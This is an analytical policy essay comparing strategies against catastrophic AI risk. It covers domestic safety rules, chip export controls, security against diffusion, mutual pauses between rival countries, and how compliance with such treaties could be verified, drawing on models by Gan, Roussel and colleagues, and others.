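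Embedded evaluators can't replace wider openness. Two people working for three weeks can examine one system, but they can't try the range of ideas that hundreds of outside researchers would bring. Companies also invite evaluators voluntarily, so unless a law required the arrangement, a company that disliked a report could decline to renew it. Evaluators with employee-level access are also a security risk because they could be disloyal insiders, a threat that RAND's third security level has to guard against.

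Nationality could also limit the arrangement. A British evaluator working inside Anthropic in June would have been subject to the same ban as the company's foreign staff, and the exemption two weeks later covered employees and selected partners. Another emergency order during a dangerous training run could remove some of the people best placed to notice the danger. The government could avoid this by exempting approved safety evaluators in advance, with the same security checks it requires of Americans.

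## Combining safety rules at home with controls abroad

Evaluators and safety rules restrain only the companies subject to them. If a rival country keeps developing AI, a rule that makes American AI safer can still raise global risk. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Li Gan works out when this happens by adding a second country to the single-company takeoff model. The starting assumptions are the same, including an 18-month takeoff and a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed, so the results are more useful for comparing policies than for predicting how dangerous each would be.

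### How a follower catches up

In the model, the trailing country advances by doing its own research and by learning from the leader:

follower's speed = own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

The follower's own research speeds up as it adds chips and its models improve. Chip controls slow that research down. The rest of the formula is diffusion. Each month the follower closes a fraction δ of the gap by copying, through distillation, published methods or theft. Better security lowers δ.

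Gan assumes that the follower starts six months behind and, using the AI Futures Project's estimate, that it would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. These assumptions are consistent only if the follower relies heavily on copying, which supplies 81 per cent of its progress at the start and closes 10.6 per cent of the gap each month. As the follower approaches a stopped leader, it has less left to copy and must close the last part of the gap mostly through its own research.

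A simpler version of the model assumes that the follower's own research proceeds at a constant speed a. If the gap is G when the leader stops, the follower catches up in ln(1 + u)/δ months, where u = δG/a is the ratio of the follower's progress from copying to its progress from its own research. The lead in months is G/(a + δG). When copying supplies 80 per cent of the follower's progress, u is 4 and catching up takes twice as long as the lead. When copying supplies half, u is 1 and the follower closes a six-month lead in only 8.3 months.

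A follower that is six months behind, has as much compute as the leader, and has nothing to copy would catch up in 4.4 months. It would take less than six months because the follower would have more chips than the leader had when it made the same progress.

The baseline may be too favourable to the leader. It sets the follower's research speed at 13 per cent of the leader's at the same level of capability. If research speed grows with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, that implies the follower has only 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute. Alexander estimated that China had about a tenth of American compute, which would give a research speed of 32 per cent. In the paper's nearest case, 27 per cent, catch-up takes 9.1 months instead of 12.

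### Why some safety rules raise the world's risk

If both countries go at full speed, the chance that one of them causes a catastrophe is 80 per cent. The leader's AI accounts for 67 percentage points and the follower's for 13. The calculation assumes that the danger ends once either country completes its takeoff, perhaps because the winner can shut down the other's project.

A monthly cap on the risk that the leading country's companies may run would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 65 per cent if the follower didn't exist. With the follower racing, the cap would raise the world's risk from 80 to 97 per cent. Requiring companies to do their research with older models would similarly lower the leader's own risk to 68 per cent but raise the world's to 87.

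Both rules slow the leader mainly near the end of the takeoff, when its models are most dangerous. That gives the follower time to nearly catch up. Two very powerful AI projects then run for months, and the follower has much less safety knowledge because Gan assumes it learns at half the leader's rate. Under the risk cap, the follower's contribution to risk rises from 13 points to 47.

One version of minimum compute shares reserves 25 per cent for safety and 70 per cent for customers, which leaves 5 per cent for capability research. This slows the leader from the first month, so it spends most of the extra time with weaker models. The world's risk falls to 41 per cent.

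More than half of that improvement comes from the additional safety research rather than the slower pace. If companies raise safety research to 25 per cent of compute by taking chips only from customer use, the lead does not shrink and the world's risk falls to 57 per cent.

Minimum shares can also slow the leader too much. If companies keep less than about 0.85 per cent of their compute for capability research, the follower overtakes them. The common rule that looked best for three companies without a foreign rival allowed only 0.06 per cent for capability research, so the follower would overtake them in less than 14 months.

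The AI Futures Project nevertheless considers a cap on risk the best rule if assessors can apply it well. Lifland and colleagues argue that a cap rewards companies for fixing a specific danger instead of just slowing down, and that it slows them late in the takeoff, when time is most useful. Gan's model leaves out most of these advantages. Its cap also stays the same whatever the follower does, whereas Lifland and colleagues would loosen theirs if China sped up. But they accept that if rivals can easily steal or distil models, it may be better to slow down earlier, while models are less capable and there is less to copy. A country with poor security therefore has more reason to choose minimum compute shares.

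The results depend even more on when the danger ends. If the follower's AI can still cause a catastrophe after the leader finishes, the race carries a 99 per cent risk. A year's pause by the leader lowers the risk only to 94 per cent, and the minimum shares lower it to 86 per cent. In this case, making the follower safer matters more than staying ahead of it. If the follower adopted half of the leader's safety progress, the risk with the pause would fall from 94 to 47 per cent.

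Lifland and colleagues' design for the minimum safety share could help with this. Companies would publish the results and most of the code from work done with the compute set aside for safety, so a company that used it for capability research would be giving that research to its competitors. Auditors would mainly have to check that companies published the work, rather than decide whether each project counted as safety. Chinese developers could read it too, which would spread safety methods along with any capability advances in the published work. Lifland and colleagues suggest starting at about 5 per cent of compute and raising the share if the published work is mostly about safety.

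### What slowing the follower adds

Chip controls and better security do little in this model if the leader keeps racing. Even if they stopped the follower completely, the world's risk would fall only from 80 per cent to the 75 per cent that the leader creates alone. They help more when the leader pauses, because a slower follower lets the leader pause for longer.

The table shows how the world's risk changes when the leader pauses at the start of the takeoff and uses the time for safety research.

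| Change to the follower | Catch-up time | Risk with a 12-month pause | Risk with the longest pause that keeps the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 29% | 29% |
| Its research capacity grows half as fast | 13.3 months | 28% | 24% |
| Its own research is 25 per cent slower | 13.5 months | 28% | 24% |
| Diffusion is half as fast | 14.9 months | 25% | 18% |

The two changes that resemble chip controls each lower the risk by about five points, and most of that comes from the longer pause. Halving diffusion lowers it by about 11 points, including seven from the longer pause.

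The table doesn't show that security is a better investment than chip controls, because the changes differ in size and Gan leaves out their cost. In the simpler version of the model, a 10 per cent cut in either the follower's own research or diffusion adds about 0.6 months. Halving diffusion would also be difficult, because companies would have to tighten their defences together.

The model also assumes that the follower's safety work continues at the same rate whatever the leader does. If a chip shortage made Chinese developers cut that work, the cut could cancel a gain of a few points. Security could also backfire if companies kept their safety findings as secret as their weights, because the follower would learn less about safety. This matters most if the follower's AI stays dangerous after the leader finishes.

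A better combination would guard the weights and training methods but publish safety results. Embedded evaluators could help companies separate the safety results from the material they need to guard. Gan doesn't calculate the effect of this combination. Its benefit depends on whether developers in the other country use what the evaluators publish.

### Why an agreement weakens over time

A mutual pause can reduce the risk much further than a pause by the leader alone, mainly because it can last longer. If both countries stop capability research for a year and continue their safety work, the world's risk is 27 per cent, only slightly below the 29 per cent if the leader pauses alone. But the leader can't pause alone for more than a year without losing its lead. A mutual pause of two years lowers the risk to 7 per cent, and one of three years to 2.3 per cent. If the follower's AI stays dangerous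 after the leader finishes, however, the risk with a two-year mutual pause is 79 per cent instead of 7.

Either country may cheat, so the other needs time to discover a secret programme and restart its own. The time available shrinks during the pause because both countries keep adding chips. At the start of the pause, a follower that cheated would need 12 months to reach the leader's level. After a year it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, even though the gap in capability stays the same.

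Gan uses a game to find out when this makes an agreement fail. Each country values the possible outcomes as follows:

- 3.2 if it advances in secret and the other doesn't respond in time
- 2.5 if both keep to the pause
- 1.0 if both race
- 0.6 if it waits while the other advances

If inspectors catch a cheat in time, the other country restarts and both end up with 1.0. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of getting caught in time reaches 32 per cent, because its expected payoff is then 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as from keeping to the pause. If inspectors have 12 months, they need to find a secret programme at a rate of about 3.2 per cent a month. With less time they need a higher rate, which requires more burdensome inspections. At 6.9 months, the inspections reduce each country's payoff by 1.5, as much as it gains by pausing instead of racing. The follower's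 catch-up time falls to 6.9 months in month 18.9, and after that neither country would accept enough monitoring to deter cheating.

These dates are for a pause scheduled to last 36 months. A follower that cheated near the end of a shorter pause couldn't catch up before the leader restarted on schedule. By Gan's figures, a pause of about 25 months would end before this kind of cheating became worthwhile, although the follower could still narrow the gap.

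An agreement can last longer if each country also commits to the same amount of safety research and lets the other check it. This makes keeping the agreement more valuable and moves the limit from month 18.9 to month 25.5. The benefit disappears if checking the safety research adds more than 27 per cent to the cost of monitoring. Halving the cost of monitoring, with no other change, extends the limit to month 31.8. By then, too little of the 36-month pause remains for a country that cheats to catch up, so the whole pause could hold. Doubling the cost makes an agreement impossible from the start. Giving the follower as much compute as the leader has the same effect unless monitoring becomes cheaper.

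The dates are less certain than their decimal places suggest. A 32 per cent chance of detection is enough to deter only a government that weighs the gains from cheating against the risk of being caught, and a country that cheated would still go undetected about two times in three. A government that insisted on a 90 per cent chance of catching a cheat would need six times as much monitoring, which neither country in the example would pay for.

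Gan also assumes that the governments in the game expect a 40 per cent risk if both race, although the rest of the model implies 80 per cent. If they expected the risks the model implies, a country that caught its rival cheating would at first prefer to keep waiting, because restarting the race would be too dangerous. The threat to restart would become believable only after 6.1 months of safety research, and the agreement would hold only from then until month 10.4. The five-year pause in the AI Futures Project's Plan A would last longer than all of these limits.

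Slower growth in compute would directly delay the limit. If compute doubled every three months instead of every six, the limit would come at month 10.9 instead of month 18.9. If both countries stopped adding chips, growth in compute would no longer shorten the response time. Chip controls on only one country wouldn't have the same effect, because the leader's ability to cheat would keep growing.

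The forum post *AI breakout time* (September 2026) suggests another remedy, modelled on the former Iran nuclear deal, which aimed to keep the country at least a year away from a bomb. A treaty would set its limit low enough that anyone who cheated would need two or three years to build a gravely dangerous AI. If someone leaked a more efficient training method, the treaty's authority could lower the limit and order companies to destroy the weights of their best models. This would restore some of the lost time, but companies would strongly resist, and the authority couldn't recall open-weight models.

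### When a moratorium serves a country's own interest

Gan assumes that each country prefers a mutual pause to a race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines when stopping the development of superintelligence would be in each country's interest. In its model, each country either races, with a 15 per cent risk of losing control if it wins, or pauses, with no such risk. A safe win is worth 1, a safe second place is worth 1 − W, and loss of control harms both countries by an amount C.

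The paper's formulas give exact thresholds for two equally capable countries that consider second place worthless (W = 1) and are fairly sure what it takes to build superintelligence. If one country pauses, the other can raise its chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent by racing. If loss of control is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, both race. If it is more than 8.9 times as bad, each pauses whatever the other does. Between those values, each pauses only if it trusts the other to pause too.

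The thresholds change when one country is ahead. Suppose the leader would win 73 per cent of the time if both countries made the same choice. The leader would join a mutual pause if C was above 0.4, but the follower would join only if C was above 2.8, because pausing would mean giving up its best chance of overtaking. If C is 2, a mutual pause can hold between equal countries but not between these two, because the follower races whatever the leader does and the leader's best response is to race too.

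Controls that widen a lead can make an agreement easier to police but harder for the follower to accept. In Gan's game, if the leader expects 55 per cent of the control after a race instead of 50 per cent, the follower gains less by cooperating, and the agreement's limit falls from month 18.9 to month 10.8.

Sharing the benefits of AI could lead the follower to accept a pause even when the leader is far ahead. In Roussel and colleagues' model, if second place were worth 0.3 instead of nothing, the follower would accept the pause once C was above about 1.7. At C = 2, both countries could keep the pause again. A promise to share medicines, income or access to AI could support an agreement that controls alone would undermine, if the follower believed the promise.

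The authors think governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, and cite open letters, polls, the AI safety summits and the 2023 US executive order on AI. This is weak evidence about what governments would do now, since the next administration revoked that order. Progress in AI may also make a moratorium less likely, because countries in the model are more willing to race when they are more certain they can build superintelligence.

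### Checking compliance through chips

An agreement needs a way to detect cheating that both countries will accept. Inspectors can monitor known data centres and track new chips from the factory, but *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that hidden data centres are the weak point.

Researchers have traced about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the rest but leave about a million unaccounted for. Satellites can usually find a data centre with the power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips because its cooling equipment is unusually large for the building. In one test, software found every site above that size and missed all four below it. A site with 100 chips fits in a shipping container. If a country hides its data centres, outsiders can't rule out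 sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

A site with 10,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of their top speed would perform 10^25 operations, the European Union's threshold for systemic risk, in about a month. The strict treaty proposed by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues would forbid training runs a tenth of that size, which the site could complete in three days.

But the site would be small compared with a national programme, and Gan assumes that a cheating follower secretly runs its whole normal programme. If inspections forced the follower to hide its work and use only a tenth of its chips, its own research would fall to about a third of its normal speed. Inspectors would have more time to find the hidden work, so even imperfect monitoring could make an agreement last longer.

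Controlling chips isn't enough, because better algorithms let cheaters do more with the chips they have. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that about half of the algorithmic innovations in two well-known models required fewer than eight H100s to develop. No known method could find every cluster that small. Testing whether an idea works at scale takes many more chips, which makes it easier to detect. The paper lists 28 ways to check for or discourage forbidden research, including rewards for whistleblowers, inspectors based inside AI companies and AI systems that review research code. If AI systems come to do most of the research, they will be easier to copy and hide than human researchers, but monitoring them would raise fewer legal objections.

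Checks introduced for export controls could later help monitor a treaty. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes checks that governments could introduce in about a year to learn where exported chips are, who uses them and for what. The chip meters that a treaty most needs could come too late. Ansari estimates that they would become widespread between mid-2032 and 2035 if development began in January 2027, and that a few manufacturers may control the chip supply only until some time between 2032 and 2036. On-site inspections could begin before the meters are available.

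China would also have to trust that an American chip contained no hidden switch, and the United States would worry about Chinese tampering. In *Part III* of a series on secure AI hardware, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest that each chip could have two security processors, one built by each side, and lock itself if their outputs differed. Each side could also design the tamper-proof casing for the other's chips. Inspectors would then take apart a random one in every thousand chips produced. If someone had altered 1,000 chips, the inspectors would have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one of them.

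*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes linking chip sales to safety rules. An international agency would certify each country's regulation of frontier AI, and only certified countries could import the most advanced chips. If China still wanted American chips, it could then escape the controls by regulating its developers. Belfield expects such institutions to take years or decades to build.

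### Comparing the combinations

The percentages in the table are the chance that either country causes a catastrophe, compared with 80 per cent if both race. Unless otherwise noted, they are based on the assumption that the danger ends when one country completes its takeoff.

| Policy or combination | Predicted effect | Source | Assumption that would reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls alone | The risk falls to 75% at best, even if they stop the follower | Calculated from *Agreements Have a Clock* | The controls make the follower cut safety work or start a state-backed race |
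| Security alone | The risk falls to 75% at best | Calculated from *Agreements Have a Clock* | Secrecy also keeps safety findings from a follower whose AI stays dangerous |
| A year's pause or minimum compute shares at home | 29% with the pause, 41% with the shares | *Agreements Have a Clock* | Safety research achieves little, so delay mostly prolongs the danger |
| A fixed cap on monthly risk at home | 97% | *Agreements Have a Clock* | The follower slows down too, or AI greatly speeds up safety research late in the takeoff |
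| Outside evaluation alone | Competitors can hold back more easily; no estimate of the total risk | Fudenberg and Koh | Evaluators reveal a close race but nobody can restrain it |
| Chip controls with a pause at home | 24%, compared with 29% for the pause alone | *Agreements Have a Clock* | The follower cuts its safety work by enough to cancel the gain |
| Security with a pause at home | 18% if security halves diffusion | *Agreements Have a Clock* | The follower loses access to safety findings that it would have used |
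| Security with outside evaluation | No estimate for the combination; with a year's pause, sharing half of safety progress cuts the risk from 94% to 47% if the follower's AI stays dangerous | *Agreements Have a Clock* | Published findings speed up capabilities more than safety |
| Mutual limits alone | 7% with a two-year pause | *Agreements Have a Clock* | One country can cheat without the other finding out in time |
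| Mutual limits with controls that widen the lead | The follower may refuse a pause that an equal would accept | Roussel and colleagues | The leader credibly promises to share the benefits of AI |
| Mutual limits with shared safety research | About 4% with a two-year pause; the limit for a longer pause moves from month 18.9 to month 25.5 | *Agreements Have a Clock* | Checking the safety research raises monitoring costs by more than 27 per cent, which cancels the extra time |
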